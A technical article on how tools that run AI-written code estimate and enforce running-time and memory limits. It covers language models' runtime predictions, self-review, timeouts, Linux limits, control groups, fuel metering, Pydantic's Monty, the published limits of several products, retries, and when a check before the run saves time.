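### From a growth rate to seconds

The growth rate alone isn't enough to estimate a script's running time. A quadratic script that takes a thousandth of a second on 100 items takes about 28 hours on a million, and differences in the time per step can change the total by another factor of ten or more. A language model may not have access to the number of rows in the file, and it usually can't determine how busy the machine is.

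A tool can get the missing numbers from a trial run and a count of the input rows. Suppose a model correctly labels a script as quadratic, a trial on 1,000 rows takes 0.05 seconds, and the file has a million rows. The estimate is then 0.05 × 1,000² seconds, or about 14 hours. If the model mislabels the script as linear, the estimate is only 50 seconds, and a tool with a one-minute limit lets the script run. A second trial on 2,000 rows would reveal the mistake.

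In *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, Bogomolov and Zharov (2026) asked 12 models to predict running times directly. They used 435 examples of tests from real Python projects and gave the models the code that each test executed. The best model, GPT-5.4, was off by a factor of about 4 on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 by a factor of about 15. The lowest average error for peak memory was also a factor of about 4.

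Most models estimated too high. An error of that size matters little if a script would run for 14 hours and the limit is one minute, because an estimate of three hours leads to the same decision. But the estimates also varied less than the actual times. When the actual time rose tenfold, GPT-5.4's estimate rose only about sixfold, so the same trend would produce estimates that are too low on much longer runs. Similarly, Bogomolov and Zharov noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supervised their experiments, always predicted about 20 minutes, whether a run took 7 minutes or two hours.

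Language models can also greatly underestimate running time. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on predicting how long a graphics processor would take to generate text with given settings. Of two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated the time by 99% on average and GPT-OSS-120B by 90%. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, but its average error was still 4.5 times that of a simple statistical method that had learned from 32 measured runs.

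Including five measured examples in the prompt greatly reduced Claude's error on this task, though it increased the error on one kind of training job, where Claude without examples had the lowest percentage error of any method. A few measurements from the user's own machine therefore seem worth including, but they don't reliably improve the estimate.

A model trained only for this kind of prediction can be small. *Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 300 million parameters, far smaller than a chat model. It ranked contest programs by memory use with a correlation above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A tool could use such a model to choose which scripts need a slower check. But a ranking alone doesn't show whether a script fits in 5 GiB, because the order could be right even if every prediction were ten times too low.

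### When a model reviews its own code

The easiest option is to ask the model that wrote the script to check it, but the check may repeat the original mistake. Suppose the model writes `name in others` inside a loop as if `others` were a set, when it is a list returned by a library function. If the model again treats `others` as a set during the review, it will rate the line as fast. A review can help when the model is able to detect the problem but did not account for running time when writing the script.

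In tests on other kinds of mistakes, models have caught some of their own errors and missed others. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that had proven security flaws and identified 70 as vulnerable. They missed the other 19 (21.3%), even though the request told them to look for security problems.

Results can depend on whether the work is presented to the model as its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often failed to correct errors in their own answers but corrected the same errors in someone else's. This "blind spot" rate averaged 64.5%. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), that average covers 14 open-source models that don't reason before answering, so current models may behave differently. A tool can partly avoid the problem by presenting the script in a new conversation, without the messages that led to it.

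Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested review on 116 programming problems. The reviewer had to look for inefficiencies as well as errors and could not run the code. These are the shares of programs that passed the tests:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

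GPT-5.5 improved its own programs a lot by reviewing them, while Claude fixed three of its own and broke three others. Review by a different model can also do harm, as when GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs and broke 13 that had worked. The reviewer always had to return a complete program, which may have encouraged needless rewriting. A tool that asks the reviewer only for a warning would avoid that risk.

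Two models can still find more errors than one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from using two different models. Song also cites earlier work in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

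None of these four tests measures mistakes about running time separately. The closest evidence still comes from the email package, where a model that only read the code missed 93% of the slow functions. The model had not written that code, so the misses can't be due to difficulty spotting problems in its own work.

Timing the script is a check that doesn't depend on the model's assumptions, such as the type of `others`. If `others` is a list, the search takes about four times as long when both lists double in length. A reviewer allowed to run two or three short trials can therefore catch a mistake it would miss by rereading the code.

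## Stopping a program while it runs

A tool can enforce a limit during the run by measuring what the program has used so far and stopping it at a set amount. This requires no prediction, so it works even if no analyser could find a bound for the program. Each kind of limit covers only one resource, though, so a program can stay within one limit while wasting another resource.

### Isolation without limits

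The recursive Fibonacci function needs no files, network access or other processes, so `fib(60)` would run for days even in a perfectly isolated sandbox.

Many sandboxes are containers, which separate programs from each other while sharing the host's operating system. Docker, a widely used container system, sets no limits on a container's memory or processor use by default, according to its documentation page *Resource constraints*, so whoever starts the container has to set them.

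Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for agents that act by writing Python, can run the agents' code in a Docker container. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* lists the container's run settings as an optional argument, so the developer has to add any resource caps. *Secure code execution*, Hugging Face's guide to an earlier version of the library, has an example that caps the container at 512 MB of memory, half a processor core and 100 processes. The guide also recommends a time limit, but the example doesn't include one, so an endless loop in that container would occupy half a core until someone stopped it.

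### Wall-clock time

A wall-clock timeout stops a program once a set time has passed since it started. It stops endless loops, `fib(60)`, the pair loop and commands waiting for input that never comes. No other limit stops all of these. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* states a maximum runtime of 30 seconds, after which the model receives a timeout message and possibly partial output.

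The clock also runs while the program is waiting for a processor. A script that needs 40 seconds on an idle machine takes 80 if it has the processor only half the time. With a 60-second limit, the script succeeds or fails depending on what other users are running.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a related problem, which Bolin describes in *waiting for an elicitation should not count against a shell tool timeout*. When a command with a 10-second limit needed the user's approval, the wait counted towards the limit, so only very fast users could avoid a timeout. Codex now pauses the clock while it waits for approval.

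A timeout doesn't limit how many cores a program uses. On a 64-core machine, a parallel program can use 64 minutes of processor time in one minute. A timeout also applies to each run separately. If the agent that repeated one test command 56 times had reached a two-minute limit every time, those runs would have taken almost two hours.

### CPU time

A CPU-time limit counts only the time processors spend running the program, so delays caused by other programs hardly matter. A program that runs on four cores at once reaches a 60-second limit in 15 seconds.

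Linux can set such a limit for each process, which is a running program with its own memory. When a process reaches its soft limit, the operating system's kernel sends it a signal, a short message that interrupts it. The signal normally ends the process, but a program can catch it and continue, according to the Linux manual page *setrlimit(2)*. The kernel then repeats the signal every second until the process reaches a hard limit, and then sends `SIGKILL`, which no program can catch.

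A program that is waiting can run indefinitely under a CPU-time limit. The call `time.sleep(10**9)` lasts almost 32 years and uses practically no processor time, so a tool with a CPU-time limit also needs a wall-clock limit. The CPU-time limit also applies to each process separately, so a program limited to 60 seconds can start 100 child processes that together use 100 minutes of processor time.

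### Child processes

Child processes also complicate timeouts. When an agent runs a command, the harness usually starts a shell, the shell starts the program, and the program may start others. If the harness stops only the first process, the others can keep running.

Until November 2025, a timeout in Codex ended only the process that Codex had started directly. King and Bolin (2025), in *Kill shell tool process groups on timeout*, reproduced this fault with a development web server that starts processes of its own. Those processes kept running after the timeout and held the terminal open, so Codex kept waiting until a person intervened. OpenAI's *Avoid hang when tool's process spawns grandchild that shares stderr/stdout* describes a similar fault, in which Codex waited for the command's output to end while a surviving process still had the output open. A timeout that ends only the first process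 can therefore leave the agent stuck as well as waste processor time.

King and Bolin fixed the problem by starting each command in its own process group, a set of processes that can receive a signal together. At the timeout, Codex sends `SIGKILL` to the whole group. The build tool Bazel does the same (jmmv.dev, 2019). The processes may still be running after the signal is sent, and they could conflict with the tool if it immediately deletes their files or starts the next command. The tool should first check that they have ended.

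The standard Linux command `timeout` can leave processes running too. In its foreground mode, which is for programs that need the user's terminal, the time limit doesn't apply to the command's children, according to GNU's manual. A program can also move a child into a new process group, where a signal to the old group won't reach it. Shutting down the whole container still ends that child.

Many tools first send a stop signal that lets the program save its work before exiting. A proposed change to Continue, an open-source coding assistant, sends such a signal after two minutes, then sends `SIGKILL` five seconds later if the process is still running.

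In the forum post *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reported that processes named `log` kept using the processor after the agent's tests had apparently finished. The user said the stop button had no visible effect. This is a single report and doesn't establish the cause.

### Memory and control groups

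A memory cap can stop a program within seconds if the program stores too much data, as with the script that lists every order of 12 stops, but it doesn't stop runaway programs that store little.

Linux can cap the memory of a single process. GNU's *Limits on Resources* explains that when a process reaches its cap and requests more, the request fails. Python usually reports this as a `MemoryError` with the line number, which helps the model find the mistake. One of these caps, which limits a process's data, did not cover `mmap`, a common way to obtain large blocks of memory, until Linux 4.7, according to the manual page published by Arch Linux. Each process has its own cap, so ten processes capped at 1 GB each can use 10 GB in total.

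A control group is a set of processes that share one set of resource limits. New processes normally join their parent's group, so a program gains no extra memory by starting child processes. Docker uses control groups to enforce its containers' limits.

When a control group reaches its memory cap and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends one or more processes in the group with `SIGKILL`. Python then raises no `MemoryError`, and the program can't save anything. Without a cap, the out-of-memory killer acts only when the whole machine runs short of memory, and it may end another user's program.

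The model may receive no explanation of why its program ended. Claude Code has an optional cap on the total memory used by all commands in a session. Anthropic's documentation warns that when the kernel ends a command because of this cap, the result doesn't mention the cap. The return code is also ambiguous. A shell conventionally reports 128 plus the number of the signal that ended a program, so `SIGKILL`, number 9, gives 137. A harness that uses `SIGKILL` for timeouts can produce the same number. A model that receives only 137 might look for an error in correct code or request more time when the program needs to use less memory.

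Control groups can also cap a program's share of a processor. This protects other programs, but it makes a runaway program run longer. A script that needs 28 hours on a full core takes 56 hours on half a core.

### Processes, files and output

A process cap stops programs that keep starting copies of themselves. If each process starts two more, the twentieth generation has over a million. Once the program reaches the cap, attempts to start another process fail with an error. The cap does not stop a single process that computes for days.

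Linux's per-process file-size limit applies to each file separately, so a program can still fill the disk with many small files. A cap on the total size of the workspace prevents this. Anthropic's containers, for example, have 5 GiB of storage.

*Secure code execution* illustrates the problem with a loop that saves 10,000 images without any error from smolagents' interpreter. Hugging Face exaggerates when it warns that the loop would bloat the disk. The images are plain blue squares of 100 × 100 pixels, and 10,000 such files would take about 40 MB if each used a 4 KB disk block. The loop as printed also reuses one file name, so it would leave only one file. With larger images, though, the same number of passes could fill a disk.

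The harness also needs to cap output. If it keeps all of a program's output in its own memory, `while True: print("x")` can exhaust that memory even though the program itself uses very little. Claude Code instead writes the output to a file and kills a command that prints more than 5 GB. By default it reads back at most 30,000 characters, which keeps the output from filling the model's context but doesn't stop the program.

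### Counting operations

An interpreter can limit the number of operations a program performs instead of how long it runs. The local interpreter in smolagents works through a script's syntax tree one operation at a time. *Secure code execution* describes a cap on the total number of elementary operations and shows `while True: pass` ending with an error after 1,000,000 iterations. An operation cap stops the same script at the same point on any machine, however busy, so failures are easier to reproduce than with a time limit.

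The operation count can still be a poor measure of time. In ordinary Python, a `while` loop that goes through a two-million-character text takes about 0.2 seconds, but in the interpreter it would hit the cap halfway. The interpreter counts only a few operations for `sum(range(10**12))`, because the trillion additions happen inside Python's built-in `sum`. At the reference speed, they would take about 28 hours. A time limit covers time spent inside such library code, and the local interpreter in smolagents version 1.25 has a default limit of 30 seconds, which developers can change or switch off.

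Fuel metering limits how many operations a WebAssembly program can run. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that many languages can compile to and that runs in a sandbox. The host gives the program an amount of fuel, and each instruction typically uses one unit. To avoid checking the fuel after every instruction, the runtime can add up the fuel used by each stretch of code without branches when it translates the program for the processor. It can then insert instructions that subtract these totals and check the remaining fuel at the start of loops and functions. The program ends with an error when the fuel runs out.

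For Python, this count is more complete than that of an interpreter like smolagents', because the Python interpreter itself is compiled to WebAssembly. Every comparison uses fuel when the script searches a list with `in`, as does every addition inside `sum`. Sixty seconds at the reference speed is 600 million Python steps. If each step takes 100 instructions, the host would have to supply 60 billion units of fuel.

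Fuel doesn't measure time spent waiting or work done by functions outside the WebAssembly program, such as a database query the host runs. Counting fuel also slows the program down. The WebAssembly sandbox in smolagents uses a 60-second time limit instead of fuel metering.

### Checking sizes before allocation

Monty, the software company Pydantic's interpreter for a subset of Python, combines several of these limits. It runs scripts in worker processes, which a separate host process supervises. Pydantic's developer guide *Resource Limits* describes limits on memory, execution time, recursion depth and requests to the host.

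The expression `'x' * 10**12` would create a 1 TB string. Before running the multiplication, Monty calculates the size of the result from the length of the text and the number of repetitions. If the size is above 100 KB, Monty compares it with the remaining memory allowance. Here it raises a `MemoryError` without allocating anything. It makes the same check for many other operations, including list repetition, text replacement and large integer arithmetic. When a script adds items to a list one at a time, Monty checks the size only when the list needs a larger block of memory.

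This calculation resembles an upper bound from a static check, but Monty makes it at run time, using the actual values. A static check of `'x' * n` can't use the value of `n` if it comes from a file. Monty's check covers only the next operation, though, so the script may already have run for a minute when Monty rejects an operation.

Such estimates can also raise false alarms. According to Pydantic's *Resource limits*, Monty estimates the size of an integer power by multiplying the number of bits in the base by the exponent, and then by four to allow for intermediate results. For `2 ** 1_000_000_000`, the estimate is 8 billion bits, or 1 GB, although the result takes only 125 MB. With a limit of 500 MB, Monty would refuse the calculation even though it might have fitted.

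Monty can't predict the size of everything, so it also measures memory use at regular checkpoints and raises a `MemoryError` if the script is over its limit. If memory use jumps between checkpoints and reaches a hard ceiling a few MiB above the script's limit, the worker process ends. A regular expression search that builds a group of several values for each match can cause such a jump. Monty counts the memory that the worker requests, which can be less than the process occupies, so Pydantic recommends adding an operating-system limit or a control group.

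### Checking the clock

Monty checks a script's time limit by reading the clock every 256 instructions, or about every 26 microseconds if an instruction takes as long as a step at the reference speed. But one instruction can start a long native operation, such as sorting a list, which runs in the interpreter's own compiled code. Some of these operations check the clock every 64 items, and others never do. Converting text to lower case, for example, runs to the end even if it exceeds the time limit. Its running time grows linearly with the length of the text, so the memory limit restricts how long it can take by restricting that length.

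Pydantic documents a much worse case, which this script can trigger:

```python
x = ()
y = ()
for _ in range(40):
    x = (x, x)
    y = (y, y)
x == y
```

Each pass creates a pair that refers twice to the previous one, so `x` and `y` together consist of about 80 small objects. But the comparison follows every path through the pairs, even when it leads to objects already compared. Each level doubles the number of paths, so 40 levels produce 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. At a billion paths per second, the comparison would take 18 minutes with 40 levels and more than 36 years with 60.

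Monty's clock check doesn't stop the comparison because it runs only at every 64th item of a container, and each container here has two items. The memory limit doesn't stop it either, because the comparison stores almost nothing. Printing `x` is just as slow, but it builds an ever longer text and eventually reaches the hard memory ceiling.

Only the host can stop the comparison. After the script's time limit, the host gives the interpreter a grace period, one second by default, to stop the script, and then kills the worker. With a one-second limit, the comparison would end after about two seconds. The host can also set a separate deadline for each exchange with the worker. Pydantic uses the checks inside the interpreter to give ordinary scripts a clear error message, and relies on the host's deadlines and the hard memory ceiling for safety.

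### Two clocks

Monty's time limit counts wall-clock time by default, but on Linux the developer can choose CPU time instead. Suppose a script needs eight seconds of computation, has a ten-second limit and gets only half a core because the machine is busy. It would take 16 seconds to finish, so a wall-clock limit would stop it but a CPU-time limit would not. In CPU mode, the host reads the worker's CPU time from the operating system every 5 milliseconds instead of relying on the worker's own figure. This mode also requires a wall-clock deadline, because a blocked worker uses no CPU time.

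With either clock, the time limit excludes time the script spends waiting for the host, such as while a search function supplied by the host runs. Without another limit, a script could keep making such requests forever. Monty therefore allows 1,000 requests per session by default, and developers can change this number but not remove the limit. If each request took a minute, the session could still last almost 17 hours.

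The time limit also restarts with each new piece of code the host sends. An agent could send a hundred scripts that each run for just under the limit, and Monty wouldn't add up their times. To limit the whole task, the host has to track the total time itself.

### After a forced stop

A time limit can interrupt Monty in the middle of an operation, while some of its internal records are out of date. Later code might then work with damaged data, so Pydantic tells developers to discard the session after a time or memory error. But Monty keeps the session open and accepts more code, and the next script may appear to work. A harness that reports the error and lets the model continue in the same session would be relying on data that may be damaged.

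A forced stop has similar effects outside Monty. If the harness kills a script that is rewriting a file, the file may be incomplete, and a retry may read it as if it were whole. Starting a new session doesn't repair the file.

Monty has stronger limits than smolagents, but it applies no time or memory limit unless the developer sets one. The local interpreter in smolagents has a 30-second time limit by default, but it has no memory setting and runs inside the agent's own environment. If a script fills the machine's memory, the out-of-memory killer may end the agent along with the script.

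### Published limits

The following limits come from product documentation available in early December 2026:

| Tool | Time limit | Memory | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hosted code tool | 90 seconds per Python cell in programmatic tool calling | 5 GiB | 1 CPU, 5 GiB of disk |
| Google Cloud's Gemini code execution | 30 seconds | not stated | no reading or writing of files |
| OpenAI's Code Interpreter | not stated | 1 GB by default, or 4, 16 or 64 GB | container expires after 20 unused minutes |
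| Hugging Face's smolagents 1.25, local interpreter | 30 seconds by default | no setting | 50,000 characters of printed output by default |
| Pydantic's Monty | none unless set | none unless set | 1,000 nested calls and 1,000 requests to the host by default |

Google's figure may be older than the others, because the examples beside it still use Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Programmatic tool calling lets Claude write Python that calls other tools from inside the sandbox. A cell is one piece of code in such a session. In the latest version of the tool, Claude is told about the 90-second limit on each cell so that it can plan long computations. A whole tool call also has a maximum time, but Anthropic doesn't give the figure. OpenAI's 20 minutes count only while nobody is using the container, so they don't limit running time.

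For coding agents, the main limit is the time allowed for each command:

| Agent | Default limit per command | When the command reaches it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 minutes, or up to 10 if Claude requests it | usually moves to the background | December 2026 |
| Codex | probably 10 seconds | Codex kills the process group | November 2025 |
| Continue | 2 minutes | polite stop signal, then `SIGKILL` | proposed change, undated |

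Codex's default time limit is uncertain. King and Bolin give it as one second, but Bolin mentions 10 seconds in the same month, and that figure also appears in similar code from another project on Docs.rs. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a 60-second default for calls to external tools but no setting for shell commands. OpenAI's sample settings also list a five-minute maximum for waiting on a background terminal. After that, Codex stops waiting, but the program keeps running.

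Claude Code's two-minute limit doesn't normally stop a program either. It moves the command to the background. In a session on a user's own computer, a background command has no time limit, so one that computes `fib(60)` can run for days unless Claude or the user stops it. In unattended sessions, Anthropic usually allows 30 minutes after the move, so the same command would stop after about 32 minutes. Claude then learns why it stopped and can restart it with a longer limit.

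### What a timeout leaves unknown

Suppose a tool stops every program after 60 seconds. At the reference speed, these four all time out, although they would have needed very different times:

| Program | Time it would have needed |
|---|---|
| Loop with 610 million passes | 61 seconds |
| Pair loop on a million rows | about 14 hours |
| Shortest route through 20 stops | about 7,700 years |
| `while True: pass` | unlimited |

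The timeout shows only that each program needed more than 60 seconds in that run. Rerunning them with a ten-minute limit would let the first program finish but wouldn't distinguish between the other three. Memory caps have the same weakness. The script that lists every order needs slightly more than 5 GiB for 11 stops and many times that for 12, but under a 5 GiB cap it fails in the same way both times.

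Partial output can help if the script reports its progress. The pair loop processes about 600 of its million rows in the first minute. If it prints the row number every hundred rows, the model can estimate from the last line that the full run would take about 28 hours. That is twice the true time, because later rows need fewer comparisons, but it is accurate enough to show that the script needs a different method. For `fib(60)`, a running count of calls would help only if the model also knew the total, which it would have to calculate from the code.

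## Choosing limits and combining them with checks

A time limit that is too low stops programs that would have finished, and one that is too high lets each runaway program waste more time. The best value depends on how long the tool's ordinary programs take, which a tool builder can measure.

### Choosing a time limit

Companies that run web services also have to choose a time limit whenever one program waits for another. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends first choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, which are calls that were cut off but would have succeeded with more time. If that rate is 0.1%, the limit should be the time within which 99.9% of past calls finished.

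Agents' commands vary much more in running time than calls to a single service do. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, about 4% of calls lasted longer than a minute and some lasted for hours. A single limit that covers 99.9% of commands could therefore be hours long, which would let a short calculation with a mistake in it run for hours. Separate limits for scripts, test runs and builds reduce this problem.

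The builder also needs logs from runs with a generous limit, because a timeout doesn't show how much longer a command needed.

As the time limit rises, each further increase helps fewer programs. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 scripts, 10 are runaways, five others need between one and two minutes, and one needs between ten and twenty. Raising the limit from one minute to two wastes 10 more minutes on the runaways and lets five more scripts finish. Raising it from ten minutes to twenty wastes another 100 minutes and lets one more script finish.

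### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a February 2026 experiment that shows the drawbacks of tight limits. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which comes with recommended memory and processor capacity for each task, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

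Container systems have two settings for a resource: the amount they reserve for a container and the limit above which they kill it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief rise in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such rises.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended amounts and 0.5% without a cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement.

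Most of that gain came from letting the agent use methods that need a lot of memory, rather than from preventing crashes. Up to three times the recommended amounts, errors fell by 3.7 points, but success changed so little that chance could explain the difference. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points. In a task called `bn-fit-modify`, for example, some models begin by installing several large data-science libraries. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before the model has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which fits within those limits.

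The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. When Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends setting the two amounts separately, with the higher one just large enough to prevent accidental crashes without changing the scores. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that was about three times the recommended amount. Developers of tools for users have less reason to keep the cap that low, because an answer that needed extra memory is still useful. They can set it as high as the machine can support without disrupting its other users.

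### Limits for commands and for whole tasks

Later versions of Terminal-Bench also corrected limits that were too tight. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some of which had resource budgets too small for valid solutions to finish. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), a reviewer of the benchmark describes tasks in version 3.0 that had the same problem.

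For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers adopted Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected to need, then chose settings that left the scores unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached it, and used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

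An eight-hour limit on a task gives little protection against a single runaway program, which could use all eight hours. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for testing AI models, can therefore limit several things separately. The examples in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* combine these values:

| What the limit covers | Example value |
|---|---|
| One shell command | 3 minutes |
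| One attempt at a task, by the clock | 15 minutes |
| Working time in one attempt | 10 minutes, with 30 minutes by the clock as a backstop |

UK AISI gives these as examples, not recommendations. With the first two, an agent can run five runaway commands before its attempt ends. Working time excludes delays such as waiting for a busy model provider or a person's approval. It can also exclude real work, such as a background program running during a delay, so UK AISI advises always setting a clock limit as well.

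An agent that reaches the limit on a single command can still try something else, but when it reaches the limit on the whole attempt, Inspect ends the attempt and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as incorrect. *SpecPath* (2026), which tests coding agents with 1,200 seconds per task and 120 seconds per checking command, warns that a timeout can turn a nearly complete change into a failure.

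### What the model should know

A model that doesn't know its time limits can waste hours exceeding them. *CLI-Universe* (2026) describes an agent, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, that had to compile a program in an environment with a fixed ceiling of 120 seconds per command. The agent could request a time for each command, but requests above the ceiling had no effect. After the first timeout, it kept requesting more time, up to 72,000 seconds (20 hours). It concluded that the environment was "extremely slow", and none of its 163 commands succeeded.

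If the agent had been told about the ceiling, it would have had no reason to request longer limits, but the task might still have failed. Even `echo hello`, which only prints "hello", timed out, so the shell was probably stuck and the agent needed a new one.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's code execution tool differs from the previous version only in that its description tells Claude about the 90-second limit on each Python cell, so Claude can split a ten-minute job over many files into eight cells of about 75 seconds each. Splitting work this way also gets around the limit, so the tool needs a limit on total time too, as Monty does.

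Models don't always use information about time well. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to work on tasks for a set time. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the agents forecast how long 222 tasks would take them, they were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most forecasts were too high. These tests measured whole tasks, not single programs, but they suggest that a time limit still has to be enforced even when the model is told about it.

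The same agents judged elapsed time much better when they had timestamps or similar clues. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates of how long its finished runs had taken were typically off by 7% with these clues, and by a factor of 5.4 after Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed them. A harness can provide this evidence with little overhead by adding the running time to every result.

The tool can also report how much of a budget remains. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of their remaining tool calls. With a budget of 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on one benchmark was 12.8% with the count and 10.3% without it. Without the count, it needed a budget of 100 calls per tool to reach 12.6%, at a higher cost per question.

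The budget has to measure the resource that a runaway program uses. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of the tokens Claude has left for a task. A program that computes for an hour and prints one line uses hardly any tokens, so this countdown barely changes.

### Error messages and partial results

After a forced stop, the model has to decide whether to change the method, reduce the input or ask for more time. This invented message for the pair loop contains enough information to decide:

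```
Stopped at the 60-second time limit (longest allowed: 600 seconds).
Processor time used: 59 seconds. Peak memory: 310 MB.
Last output: row 600 of 1000000
```

The processor time shows that the program was computing throughout. If it had been 0.2 seconds, the program would probably have been waiting for input or a network reply, and a faster algorithm wouldn't have helped. The last line shows that ten minutes wouldn't be enough either.

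Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API* recommends reporting timeouts separately from ordinary failures and including any output captured so far. Its sample code does both, but at the timeout it kills only the shell it started and then waits for the output stream to close. If a child process survives and keeps the stream open, the tool can hang, as Codex did before its fix.

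Partial results are more useful if the script saves them as it goes. A script that converts 1,000 files can save each one as soon as it's converted and skip the converted ones on the next run. To avoid leaving a damaged file after a forced stop, it can write each result under a temporary name and rename it once it's complete. The next run also needs access to the saved files, which in Anthropic's hosted tool requires the new request to include the old container's identifier.

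### Background jobs

Some programs legitimately need to run for longer than a model should wait. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* lets an agent start a command in the background, check its output, stop it, or wait for it. By default, a wait lasts up to 60 seconds and then returns the output so far, while the command keeps running.

The agent instructions in *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) describe a similar arrangement, in which a return code of −1 means that a command has reached a soft time limit but is still running. The agent can then read more output, send input or interrupt the command. This suits a build that is making progress, but it relies on the model to detect a runaway.

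Background jobs therefore also need a final limit. In unattended Claude Code sessions, Claude can request up to two hours by default for a command it starts in the background. A long limit can also encourage waste. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that agents readily started full test suites lasting well over 20 minutes when a few tests of the changed code would have been enough.

### Retries

A time limit applies to each run separately, so an agent can waste at most the limit multiplied by the number of attempts.

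Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. In an example from the Amazon Builders' Library, five layers each try three times, so one request can reach the last layer 3⁵ = 243 times. In an agent system, the harness might run a failed command three times, the model might request it three times, and a scheduler might start the whole task three times. The command would then run 27 times, taking up to 54 minutes with a two-minute limit on each run. The Amazon Builders' Library generally recommends retrying in only one layer.

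Retries are meant for temporary faults, such as a network error or a busy machine. A program that needs 14 hours will time out again, so another attempt makes sense only if the program, the input or the limit has changed. Some programs, such as scripts that send emails, aren't safe to repeat.

If a program fails only because the limit was slightly too low, the tool can double the limit and retry. Suppose it tries one minute, then two, then four, until a program that needs T minutes finishes. The last limit is less than 2T, and the earlier limits add up to less than the last one, so the failed attempts take less than 2T and all attempts together take less than 3T. The tool still needs a maximum, because a true runaway would otherwise keep the doubling going forever.

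The harness should also decide when to end the whole task. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own runs up to successive steps and asked whether it could still succeed and how many resources it still needed. The models usually underestimated what they needed, and on runs that failed they tended to recognise the failure only in the last fifth. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicts failure saves 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs, but lowers the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. Even a fixed cap on rounds would therefore cut off failed runs more often than successful ones.

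### When a check before the run pays

The value of a static check depends mainly on the time limit used with it. In an example with invented figures, 10 of 1,000 scripts are runaways. The check catches eight of them and wrongly flags about 50 (5%) of the other 990.

With a 30-second limit, each caught runaway would have wasted at most 30 seconds, so the check saves at most four minutes. With a four-hour limit, it saves up to 32 hours. The number of false alarms is the same in both cases, so dividing the time saved by 50 gives the longest delay per false alarm at which the check still breaks even:

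| Time limit | Most time saved | Break-even delay per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4 minutes | about 5 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 80 minutes | about 1.6 minutes |
| 4 hours | 32 hours | about 38 minutes |

A model needs at least several seconds to rewrite a flagged script, so the check is hardly worthwhile with a 30-second limit and clearly worthwhile with a four-hour one. If only one script in 1,000 is a runaway, the break-even delays are a tenth as long: half a second for the 30-second limit and just under four minutes for the four-hour limit.

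The check's own running time counts too. If k is the average time to check one script, p the share of runaways, r the share of those that the check catches, L the time limit, f the false-alarm rate and c the delay per false alarm, the average time saved per script is at most

p · r · L − (1 − p) · f · c − k

A pattern check that takes a tenth of a second per script adds less than two minutes for these 1,000 scripts. An analyser that takes eight seconds per script, as CrossCheck did on average for small C programs, adds 2.2 hours, so it could save time overall only with the longer limits. ShadowProbe's 379 seconds per program would add 105 hours, far more than it could save even with a four-hour limit.

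The financial saving is small. At Anthropic's price of $0.05 per container-hour, 32 hours cost $1.60. Anthropic also bills for at least five minutes of execution time, so preventing 30 seconds of waste may save nothing. A check is worth more when a person is waiting for the answer or the program occupies a large machine.

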